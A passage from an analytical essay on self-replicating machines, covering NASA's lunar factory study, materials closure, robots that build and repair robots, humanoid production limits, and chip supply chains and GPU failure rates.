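| Mining robots | 4.4 | Dig, haul and level soil |
| Mobile robots | 4 | Assemble and repair machinery |
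| Central computer | 2.2 | Controls the factory |
| Fixed assembly robots, warehouse, vehicles, radio beacons | 3.1–4.2 | Build, store and move things |

The factory's total mass is between 63 and 146 tonnes. At the upper end, a factory making 100 tonnes a year would need almost 18 months to copy itself, not the one year the team assumed. Both 100 tonnes and one year were trial values. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. It described its numbers as crude estimates and its design as a proof of principle, and wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

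The seed's power supply would be about 1.7 megawatts, with estimates from 0.5 to 11.5. If it ran only in daylight, which is half the time on the Moon, it would provide about 270 megajoules for each kilogram of new factory. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 megajoules of electricity, so this looks reasonable. But another design in the same report needed power in the gigawatt range, hundreds of times as much, which suggests these figures are rough. Energy closure also depends on matter closure, because each new factory needs more solar cells, and those need very pure silicon.

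The team allowed 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, to describe the factory and its site, which is less than a cheap memory card now holds. Over a third of this was a map of the landing area. The appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* assumed that the equivalent of a 200-page book would fully describe each tank, filter or distillation tower in the main chemical plant. Nobody tested whether a robot could build a working distillation tower from 200 pages. The team also considered letting people on Earth control the factory directly, which would leave the hardest decisions to humans.

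Freitas and Merkle argue that full information closure is clearly possible because computer viruses copy themselves without help. Viruses do, but on computers that somebody else has built and keeps running. A factory's controller also has to deal with blocked pipes and worn tools.

### The last few per cent of materials

A factory on the Moon has to get its elements from lunar soil, and some are very rare there. The team measured the difficulty with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of product. For a single element it is

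*R* = *O*/(*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. The team assumed that *E* was 0.93. Lunar soil of the kind it considered is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is one-tenth aluminium has a ratio of about 1.6. The same soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. A machine that is just 1% copper therefore has a ratio of about 750, and a 100-tonne factory built that way would have to process 75,000 tonnes of soil for one copy.

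If the plant extracts all its elements from the same soil, the element that requires the most soil per kilogram of product determines how much the plant must process. NASA compared three lists of materials. A factory that used the 84 elements in American industry would need to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A shorter list of 28 elements reduced this to 1,631 kilograms, and the team's own list of 18 reduced it to 45. With each list, the factory reached 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Most of the processing therefore goes into the last tenth of the mass, and the report suggests that importing 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

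At a ratio of 40, the seed would process 4,000 tonnes of soil a year. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, this would yield only 200 kilograms of hydrogen, which the plant needs for water, ammonia and acids. The team's budget used all of it and allowed 5% for losses, and the team warned in the appendix that a major leak could seriously jeopardise the system. Chips need boron added to their silicon, and the same soil would supply 4 kilograms, enough for at least a tonne of chips. Because 4 kilograms is 0.004% of the factory's mass, a design with no boron could score 99.996% on materials closure and still lack an ingredient of its computers.

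The appendix makes a good case that lunar soil contains the right elements, but it is less convincing about quantities. The team did not attempt a full proof, which would have required listing the elements in every structure and robot. They also did not determine how the plant would recover boron, because nobody knew which lunar minerals contained it.

### Adding machines

If a factory cannot make a part, its designers can add a machine that makes it. But the factory may not be able to make some of the new machine's parts either, and then the designers must add more machines. Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters. Each correction changes some of the letters and makes another count wrong.

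NASA gave a condition for this process to end. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, *r* new parts that the factory does not yet contain. A factory of *N* parts then grows to

*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *N*/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. If *N* is 10,000 and *r* is 0.5, the complete factory has 20,000 parts. At 0.9 it has 100,000, and at 1 or above the additions never end. The report gives no measured value of *r*. Von Tiesenhausen and a colleague argued that the process must end, because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part and a finite number of machines makes them. This is correct, but it gives no useful limit, since the finite set could be as large as the world's industry.

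The best evidence that full closure in matter is possible comes from human industry. Freitas and Merkle point out that the factories of the United States, taken together, can clearly make more factories. They also cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. River Rouge made nearly all the parts of a car, but this does not show that it could make all of its own presses and furnaces. Both examples relied on human workers. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system which produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating even if people control it. Like Butler's comparison with clover, this argument does not show that machines could reproduce without people.

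The main drawback of adding machines is the added size. Freitas and Merkle quote George Friedman, who observed that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, so early factories should import them. NASA allotted 3 tonnes to electronics in its mass table, but one of today's most advanced chip-printing machines weighs more than the entire 100-tonne seed. A chip plant makes more sense when it serves a thousand factories, but then the system is not complete until all thousand exist.

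Freitas and Merkle think that very small machines could escape this problem. They describe Drexler's design for a robot arm with about 4 million atoms and 50 parts. If it placed a million atoms a second, the arm could place as many atoms as it contains in about 4 seconds. Nobody has made this arm, and the calculation leaves out the equipment that would supply it with atoms, power and instructions.

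The more elements a factory has to extract, the longer it takes to copy itself. The NASA appendix estimated that a factory equipped to extract all 84 industrial elements would take 100 to 1,000 years, because it would spend most of that time processing soil for traces of the rare ones.

### Importing chips first and making them later

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016, first published in a journal in 2013) proposed adding the machines gradually in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. Their lunar industry begins with 7.7 tonnes of equipment, including excavators, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, all controlled remotely from Earth. This equipment cannot copy itself, but it makes a cruder second generation, which is 2.5 times as heavy for the same work because the local alloys are poor. Later generations improve,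 with the third making 90% of its electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them.

The paper's plan is to stop importing electronics eventually, although those listed for the first set of equipment add up to only about 390 kilograms, or 5% of its mass. An industry that made everything else would have roughly 95% closure by mass, but it could not build a working excavator without deliveries from Earth. The paper calculates that if the Moon never makes its own chips, the mass of chips to launch will grow exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades even chips will cost too much to send.

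If the electronics are made on the Moon, the plan requires landing only 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and would leave 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots there. If the industry grows as fast as it can, the plan requires landing 41 tonnes and would leave as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

These results come from a spreadsheet and depend heavily on a few assumptions. The fast case assumed that each printer made half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial machines of the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds each generation would need up to ten years instead of two. If robots took three times as long to assemble things, the landed mass would rise to about 83 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues noted that the slower version of their industry levels off near 100 tonnes before growing rapidly, and thought the match with the 1980 seed might be significant.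 It is probably a coincidence, since the level depends on their decision to run the printers at half speed.

The electronics percentages are targets, and the paper has no design for a chip plant that would meet them. It assumes that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, although this is the hardest step for any machine population. Until then, people on Earth operate or supervise the robots, and the paper does not estimate what their work would cost. A follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), adds that a nearby human outpost would be highly desirable.

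### Making simpler machines

The other way to raise closure is to design machines that need fewer materials and fewer kinds of part. NASA's factory would use aluminium wire, insulated with spun basalt, because 4,000 tonnes of lunar soil contains less than 60 kilograms of copper. Aluminium conducts less well than copper, so the wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area, and motors wound with it are bulkier. These are minor drawbacks compared with the benefit of not needing copper. Poor alloys are a bigger problem because they make machines heavier, and a printer that makes parts at a fixed speed takes 2.5 times as long to make a machine that is 2.5 times as heavy.

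In 1995, the physicist Klaus Lackner and his colleague Christopher Wendt proposed a similar approach for Earth, using a colony of specialised robots called auxons that would operate among solar panels in a desert. According to Freitas and Merkle, the colony would use sunlight, raw dirt and air to build more panels and robots. Discover's *robot build thyself* describes suitcase-sized diggers that would scrape an inch of dirt from the ground. Other robots would carry it along ceramic tracks to electric ovens, which would extract iron, aluminium and other materials.

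A one-inch layer of ordinary soil covering one square metre weighs about 40 kilograms. It contains roughly 3 kilograms of aluminium and more than a kilogram of iron, but only about a gram of copper. The colony could therefore make frames and tracks from the ground under each panel, as long as it used very little copper. The air contains nitrogen, carbon and water vapour, which is a source of hydrogen, so the colony would avoid NASA's worst shortage.

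Freitas and Merkle give the auxons a mass of about 20 kilograms and a replication time of about 139 days, compared with 100 tonnes and a year for the NASA factory. The comparison is too favourable to the auxons, because 20 kilograms appears to be the mass of one robot, which could not reproduce without the ovens, tracks, panels and other kinds of robot.

A factory that uses aluminium wire or desert dirt still needs chips. Alex Ellery has proposed using vacuum tubes instead on the Moon. A tube needs glass, metal and a vacuum, which the Moon already has, but not the extremely fine patterns of a chip. Ellery would arrange the tubes in circuits modelled on networks of nerve cells, which could control a machine with far fewer tubes than a general-purpose computer would need.

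The 4,000 tonnes of soil that NASA's seed would process each year contains about 1.4 kilograms of tungsten, the metal Dick's factories fought over. That is enough for 140,000 tube filaments of 10 milligrams each, so the tubes' power use and mass are more serious constraints than tungsten. ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, weighed nearly 30 tonnes and used about 150 kilowatts, nearly a tenth of the seed's power. Its tubes also failed often, so a factory that relied on them would need more repair robots.

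NASA's team estimated that its factory needed some 15 billion bits of working memory. With one tube per bit and one watt per tube, that would take 15 gigawatts, about 9,000 times the seed's supply. Magnetic memory could store most of those bits without tubes, but the factory would still have far less computing power than NASA expected. Ellery's proposal is plausible for controlling a motor or a furnace. But a factory without people also needs many robots that can recognise a broken part and decide how to fix it, and the proposal is much less plausible for them.

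*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), which draws on Ellery's designs, argues that closure is easier to achieve with common minerals and simple technology. It also proposes nuclear fission with fuel from the Moon, because a reactor can run through the two-week lunar night. NASA's team had rejected nuclear power for one of its designs because a reactor would be too massive and too difficult to copy. Fuel would also be a problem. By the team's figures, 4,000 tonnes of lunar soil contains about 3 kilograms of uranium, and only about 23 grams of that is the isotope that splits readily. The factory would need to find much richer ore or process far more soil. Either would make the system larger, which simple designs are meant to avoid.

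### From paper to parts

Nobody has built any of these factories. The NASA seed, the desert colony, Metzger's lunar industry and Ellery's tube-controlled machines exist only as calculations, drawings and, at most, separate pieces of equipment. Metzger's group and others tested excavators and small oxygen plants on a Hawaiian volcano, but people built those machines in ordinary workshops.

Lack of money is part of the reason nobody has built a self-replicating factory. Frosch left NASA in 1981, and according to Freitas and Merkle the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. Von Tiesenhausen's proposal for a further study of closure also failed. Another engineer tried repeatedly to interest scientists in a prize for the first self-replicating system, and research managers reportedly replied that building one was too difficult, would take too long and was not needed for their missions. The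 lack of a working factory is therefore only weak evidence that one is impossible. It also means nobody has checked the estimates of mass, power and copying time against a real machine.

In their review *Robotic Self-Replication* (2020), Moses and Chirikjian still treated replication from raw materials as a goal, and they expected new manufacturing methods such as 3D printing to help. Printing reduces the number of separate tools a factory needs, but the printer itself contains motors, sensors and chips.

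NASA's team had proposed reaching the goal in four phases. In the first, a robot arm would assemble a second arm from supplied sub-assemblies, copy its program to the new arm and switch it on. The second arm would then have to build a third, to show that it had inherited the ability. In the second phase, the arm would also assemble other useful products from supplied parts. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make every part itself, including the parts of the machines that make parts. The fourth phase would start from rock and soil.

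## Robots that build and repair robots

NASA's plan began with a robot arm that would assemble a second arm from supplied sub-assemblies, and several laboratory robots have since done something close to this. In 2003 Jackrit Suthakorn and colleagues demonstrated a Lego robot that followed lines on the floor to four ready-made subsystems and joined them into a working copy of itself. According to *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a review of such work, magnets and specially shaped blocks held the pieces together, and the copy's controller already contained the program. Jones, Haufe and colleagues report in *RepRap* (2011) that assembly took 135 seconds. A year before the Lego robot, Matthew Moses built a machine that had to assemble 16 kinds of snap-together part. Its frame was too flexible, and it could not finish a copy without outside help.

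### Cubes, printers and frog cells

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), published in Nature, describes the best-known of these robots, a stack of cubes. Each cube is about 10 centimetres on a side, swivels along a diagonal cut and has electromagnets on its faces. According to Cornell University's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), a stack of four cubes copies itself by bending over, setting its top cube on the table and adding new cubes from "feeding stations". The unfinished copy helps by standing itself up, because one stack can't reach over another of the same height. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that the process took two and a half minutes.

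The robot could replicate only on a table that supplied power, and only while the experimenters put new cubes on the feeding stations. Each cube already contained a motor, electronics and the complete program for replication, so the robot, like Jacobson's railway cars, never copied its own description. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory built the cubes, regards self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings. He and a colleague observed that rabbits replicate well in a forest and very badly in deep space.

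In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a robot with simpler parts: lightweight blocks with circuit boards for sides, plus separate elbows, wrists, grippers and battery units. They built one robot, soldering and gluing the blocks themselves, but showed a robot making another only in simulation.

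RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer's group developed at the University of Bath, prints some of the parts for a copy of itself, and people assemble them. The first copy began working in May 2008, when it spent about 20 minutes printing a belt tensioner for itself. By Jones and colleagues' count, the printer makes 48% of its own parts, or 13% if nuts, bolts and washers are included. The second version contains 1,110 millilitres of printed plastic, which would take about 58 hours to print at its normal speed of 19 millilitres an hour. A person then has to bolt the machine together and adjust it with callipers. Because the printer doesn't make the callipers, a badly aligned parent need not produce a badly aligned copy, which avoids the decline that Kowald modelled in space probes.

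Bowyer took this division of labour from nature, and the paper quotes Butler's passage about clover. People would be the bees, and the useful things the printer made for them would be the nectar. By 2010 there were about 4,500 machines, including related printers that could make parts for a RepRap but not for themselves. In his thesis on the printer, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009), Sells estimated that three more printing heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic, could raise the self-made share to 94%. Motors, cables, the heating element and some of the electronics would still come from elsewhere.

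Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues used living parts in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021). They took stem cells from frog embryos and let them clump into balls of about 3,000 cells, which grew tiny beating hairs and swam. When they put 12 balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells, the swimmers pushed some of these into piles. Over five days, piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimmers, which the researchers then moved to a fresh dish with more loose cells. The offspring became smaller each time, and in four of five trials replication stopped after one generation.

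A computer search found that parents shaped like a C would do better. The researchers sculpted some by hand, and the best trial lasted four generations. The offspring were ordinary balls, however, so the parents did not pass on their improved shape. Von Neumann had required a self-reproducing machine to pass on such changes. The swimmers also did very little of the work of making offspring, because every loose cell already had a full set of frog genes and its own store of food.

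### Robots that absorb other robots

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that grow by taking in other robots. The basic module is a bar 28 centimetres long that can stretch to 43, with a magnet at each end. In one experiment, six bars crawled together into a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the combined robot folded into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which let it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

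A person controlled all of this from a keyboard. The folding step was especially difficult and needed a ledge for the robot to crawl off and a cylinder for it to lean on. The researchers changed the course repeatedly over 37 attempts, and first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last change. A finished pyramid could also help make another by lifting the bars from above, which worked three times out of ten in the final arrangement.

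The experiment also included a repair. The pyramid gripped a fresh bar, dropped its old walking stick, toppled over twice to get into position, and was walking with the replacement after about six minutes. The researchers called the old bar "dead", but it could still detach itself by using its motors to pull in its magnets, which a bar does automatically when its battery runs low. A bar with a jammed motor would presumably have stayed attached. The bars also contain bought motors, microcontrollers and batteries, and the materials for each bar cost more than $200.

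No known machine both makes and assembles more than a small share of itself. The cubes and bars only join finished modules, while RepRap makes simple parts but cannot assemble them. Starting from smaller and simpler parts requires a robot to do more assembly, which is probably why the successful demonstrations used so few parts.

### What people still do in robot factories

Factories have used robot arms to help make other robot arms for decades, most famously at the Japanese company FANUC, where some production reportedly runs for weeks with nobody present. People still have to supply the parts for these runs and repair the equipment. In early 2025 the American companies Figure and Apptronik announced plans to use humanoid robots to build more humanoids.

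The Chinese company UBTECH says it now uses robots to build robots. Its new plant in Liuzhou began production on 12 September 2026 and can make 10,000 humanoids a year, one every 10 minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days. A line that ran at that pace day and night would make more than 50,000 a year. The stated annual capacity therefore assumes that the plant doesn't run continuously, which could be because of human shifts, a limited supply of parts or weak demand.

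Accounts of the humanoids' jobs vary. Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините* says they work next to people, unpacking, loading and carrying components and stacking them on pallets. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* adds that in final assembly they work with driverless vehicles, manipulators and robot arms. Company officials go further in Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots*, describing robots with cameras and touch sensors that pick up small components and install them precisely, with little human involvement. It is unclear whether these are humanoids or ordinary arms. According to Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026), UBTECH's announcement said only that robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage.

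Humanoids will most likely do much of the carrying, while people and specialised machines do most of the assembly. A factory without people would also need things carried.

In Foshan, Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision run another line that can produce 10,000 robots a year. People's Daily Online's *Automated humanoids production line in place* reports that 92% of the line's "key processes" are automated. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* lists 24 assembly stages and 77 inspections. If each assembly stage is one key process, 92% would mean that 22 stages are automated and two need people, though the companies may have counted differently. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) also shows staff testing finished robots in the workshop.

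### Gearboxes and factory space

On paper, these two plants could make more humanoids in a year than the whole world did in 2025. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, put that year's output at about 16,000. They estimated that production had been doubling every six months but distrusted the trend because it started from so few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. The world made about 570,000 robot arms in the same year, with production doubling only about every eight years.

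Denain and Rivière then asked what would limit production if humanoids suddenly became very useful. One limit is the time needed to build new factories, which is usually 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine if cost doesn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months.

Reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, are the component that most limits how many humanoids can be built. A reducer trades some of an electric motor's speed for more turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Denain and Rivière assumed a humanoid with six planetary reducers, for joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that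 all of these reducers go into humanoids.

The limit is likely to rise. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, about a thousand times coarser than the nanometre tolerances of chipmaking, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière thought output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, or grow ten to thirty times if demand surged. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would become the next limit at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, unless their makers expanded too. Cameras, ordinary bearings and batteries are already plentiful.

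All these estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the industry. Denain and Rivière mostly left out robots that build robots, though they expected such robots to speed up production eventually. They estimated that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 very large factories worldwide, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These worker numbers do not include the people who make the reducers, refine the steel or mine the ore.

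Final assembly may be one of the easier jobs to hand over to robots. The American company Agility plans to employ 500 people at a plant that it hopes will make 10,000 humanoids a year. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 100 hours of labour per robot, or 167 if the plant reaches only 60% of its target, as Denain and Rivière assumed. A humanoid as capable as a person could therefore assemble another within a week if it worked nonstop, but it would still depend on people for almost every component.

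### Hands, touch and software

Robots would also need considerable manual skill to replace those people. Threading a cable through an elbow joint is much harder than carrying a box, and roboticists disagree about why humanoids struggle with such jobs. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, blames hands and touch. The journalist Clara Collier summarised his argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with Cotra and Lee. He argues that human touch is so complex that no sensors can yet record the signals people use when they handle things. Videos of people at work can show a robot where the workers' fingers go but not how hard they press.

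People rely on touch when they work with their hands. In a demonstration by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to light a match, even though their eyes and muscles worked normally.

Cotra thinks a lack of intelligence limits humanoids more than their bodies do, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. Collier mentioned another reply to Brooks, that a robot doesn't need the same senses as a person. Cars make up for poor cameras with radar and laser ranging, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. Denain and Rivière point out that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision work with simple grippers by improving the software. Timothy B. Lee, the technology journalist who debated Cotra, doubts that current hardware is close to matching the human hand.

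One way to test these explanations is to have a person operate the robot remotely. If a skilled operator can do a job using only the robot's hands and cameras, the hardware is good enough and better software could do the job too. Surgeons have sewn tissue through robotic instruments for many years, mostly with little or no sense of touch, by judging the thread's tension by eye. This is good evidence that sight can sometimes replace touch. But a surgeon has a clear, magnified view of the work, and hospitals discard the instruments after a limited number of operations.

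Repair is a harder test than surgery or assembly. On an assembly line, the same part arrives in the same position every time, but a robot repairing another may have to loosen a corroded screw or find a connector behind a motor, where its own hand blocks the camera. Brooks's argument is strongest for jobs like these. UBTECH's claim that its robots install small parts by touch would weaken his argument if somebody confirmed it independently, but only for work on an orderly production line. The carrying jobs at Liuzhou don't help settle the question, because a robot with poor hands or poor software might still do them.

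Better hands would also have more parts that can fail. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motors with their moving parts) in each hand, and a widespread move to such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. If actuators fail independently and at random, and any failure stops the robot, then a robot with *n* actuators that each last an average of *m* hours will stop every *m*/*n* hours on average. For two hands with 100 actuators in total to run an average of one week between failures, each actuator would have to last an average of 16,800 hours, or nearly two years of continuous work.

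### A fleet that repairs itself

Lee considers durability as serious a problem as dexterity. He imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. The one-week figure is not a measurement, but it is useful for working out how much labour repairs would take.

Suppose a robot runs for a week (168 hours) between failures, and each repair takes another robot 20 hours. The fleet then spends 20/168, or about 12%, of its working time on repairs. More generally, if *m* is the time between failures and *r* is the labour per repair, repairs take up *r*/*m* of the fleet's work, so a fleet with *r* equal to *m* would do nothing except repair itself.

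A broken robot also does no work until it is repaired. If one robot does the whole repair, the broken one is out of action for at least 20 hours, so each cycle lasts 188 hours. A robot spends 148 of those hours, or 79%, on work other than repairs. Two robots working together could finish the repair sooner but would use the same amount of labour.

As Lee says, a business would probably refuse to buy such a robot, because a person or a simpler machine would be cheaper. A machine population without people would have no human workers to use instead, and it could still function with 12% of its labour spent on repairs. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with ones that broke every week. If the robots ran for 1,000 hours between failures, the same repair would take 2% of the fleet's work. Makers of fixed industrial arms often claim tens of thousands of hours, which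 would bring the figure below 0.2%. A machine population would therefore do well to use fixed arms wherever it could and keep humanoids for jobs that need legs.

These figures cover only the labour of fitting a part. If making the part takes another *p* hours, including mining and transport, the share of labour spent on upkeep rises to (*r* + *p*)/*m*. A replacement motor that took 50 hours to make would raise it from 12% to 42%. At 148 hours, there would be no labour left for building new robots or anything else. Spare parts would also use scarce components needed for new robots. If 5 million humanoids each wore out one planetary reducer a year, they would need more replacement reducers than the world now makes.

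Larger modules can make repairs quicker. Lipson suggested that robots on Mars could carry spare cubes and swap out defective ones, and Wyder and colleagues' robot changed a bar in about six minutes. But each bar holds two motors, a microcontroller and batteries, so throwing one away because of a single bad motor wastes the rest. Swapping large modules reduces *r* but increases *p*, unless another robot can open and repair the old module.

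Robots could also take parts from one another, as Wyder and colleagues propose. This works well if different parts fail in different robots, because one scrapped robot can then supply many kinds of spare, but badly if the same part always fails first. In Lee's example, a scrapped humanoid has only two elbows, so it could keep another robot going for just two more weeks.

The hardest repairs could matter more than the average one. Lee thinks that for many physical tasks, a robot may be able to do 99% of the work but still need a person for the other 1%. Suppose robots can likewise fix 99 failures out of 100, and the remaining one puts a robot out of action for good. The chance that a robot survives *n* failures is then 0.99ⁿ, which drops below half after 69 failures. With a failure every 168 working hours and 20 hours for each repair, half the original fleet would be out of action in about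 a year and a half. Those robots would need parts that the others could not make, or an engineer who could diagnose the fault.

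## Chips, electricity and know-how

Robots that repair one another still need computer chips, the hardest to make of the "vitamin parts" that the lunar engineers planned to import. A machine population on Earth would at least start with a large stock of chips. Its future would depend on whether the machines could learn to make more before those wore out.

### From quartz to a working server

An AI chip begins as quartz, which is common. A furnace uses carbon to remove the oxygen at about 2,000°C, leaving silicon that is roughly 99% pure. A chemical plant turns this silicon into a liquid that boils easily, distils it repeatedly, and deposits solid silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion. Only a few companies reach this standard, among them Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the United States and Tokuyama in Japan. Their workers tap furnaces, replace electrodes and seals, and handle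 leaks of chemicals that react violently with water.

Wafer makers melt silicon in a quartz crucible and slowly pull out a single crystal, which they slice and polish. The quartz is the rarest mineral in the process, although it doesn't become part of the chip. It must be very pure to avoid contaminating the silicon, and much of the quartz that is pure enough comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies' mining in September 2024. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's wafers.

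A chip plant then prints the circuit in layers, using light to mark patterns in a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the printing machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It produces the light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin, 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Each has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. ASML stations engineers near its customers to install and repair the machines.

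Most leading AI processors come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which employs more than 80,000 people. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps during about three months in the plant. Leading plants have automated nearly all wafer movement. Wafers travel in sealed boxes on overhead rails, software chooses the next machine, and robot arms load it. People clean and rebuild the machines, replace parts that acid or plasma has eaten away, and work out why the share of working chips has dropped. In the discussion with Cotra, Lee likewise supposed that the routine tasks were already automated and that plants kept people on because machines sometimes need fixing. No public count of the remaining manual jobs seems to exist, and Cotra suggested making one as a research project.

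The processor also needs fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins most processors and memory stacks on a shared slab of silicon. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for seasoning, makes nearly all of the insulating film in the base underneath. Engineers at this stage maintain the bonding machines and investigate failed tests, since one bad joint can waste a processor and all its memory.

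In the data centre, technicians bolt the finished server into a rack, connect its cables and coolant pipes, and test it. A typical machine holds eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) and more than 100 parts a technician can replace, according to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026). The team's software at Google reads the test results and identifies the faulty part, but a technician still does the repair, which may only mean unplugging the part and plugging it back in. If several attempts fail, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

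The latest AI chips use about a kilowatt each, nearly all of which becomes heat. Besides transformers, the site therefore needs pumps, chillers and fans, and people to change filters and replace worn pumps. Large transformers are the scarcest of these, and buyers have recently had to wait two to four years for one.

### How long the chips would last

If chip production stops and chips fail at random, at the same rate regardless of age, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average chip life in years.

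| Average life | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 85% | 43% | 19% | 4% |
| 10 years | 90% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 20 years | 95% | 78% | 61% | 37% |

The longest detailed record of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analysed 19,319 of its older GPUs in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* and found that 4,220, or 22%, failed in service. The true rate was probably higher, because many of the others did not run for the full seven years. Titan had places for 18,688 GPUs but used more than 30,000 over its lifetime.

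Many of these failures occurred about three and a half years after installation. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, attributes them to corrosion of a resistor on the circuit boards, a very cheap part whose failure disabled expensive processors. It also reports that the GPUs needed three rounds of rework during the machine's life. A population of machines with millions of nearly identical boards could lose most of those boards to one such defect within a few years, unless it could solder on replacement parts.

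Records for newer chips cover much shorter periods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a language model on about 16,000 GPUs, counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. At that rate, about 10% of the GPUs would cause an interruption each year. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a run on 32,000 GPUs. Faults in GPU memory and computation caused 30% of these. With eight GPUs per server, such faults would affect about 3% of the GPUs each year.

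An interruption usually doesn't mean a dead chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that many GPU errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, cleared after a reset or a reboot, though one recovery took 23 hours. Another fault produced errors for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to trigger a reset. Software could handle this monitoring and resetting without physical work. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. In the 32,000-GPU run, seven servers caused 37 of them.

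An average life of 20 years for the chip alone therefore looks plausible, and six years looks pessimistic, as long as the failure rate doesn't rise with age. Runs of a few months are too short to show whether it does. Some published figures are shorter because they measure something other than time to failure. For example, *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) assumes that owners replace GPUs every 3.3 years, partly because AI hardware improves quickly, and many of the replaced GPUs would still work.

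Servers fail much sooner than chips. Wen and colleagues note that when one component fails, the whole machine stops. If eight GPUs last 20 years each on average, the first will fail after an average of two and a half years. After ten years, 61% of the GPUs would still work, but fewer than 2% of the servers would have all eight working. Software might be able to run a server on seven, but a failed power supply or main circuit board makes all eight unusable. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If servers broke at that rate and nobody fixed them, between 29% and 62% would still work after two years, and under 9% after ten. Robots that could move good GPUs out of broken servers would therefore add years to the useful life of the stock without making new chips.

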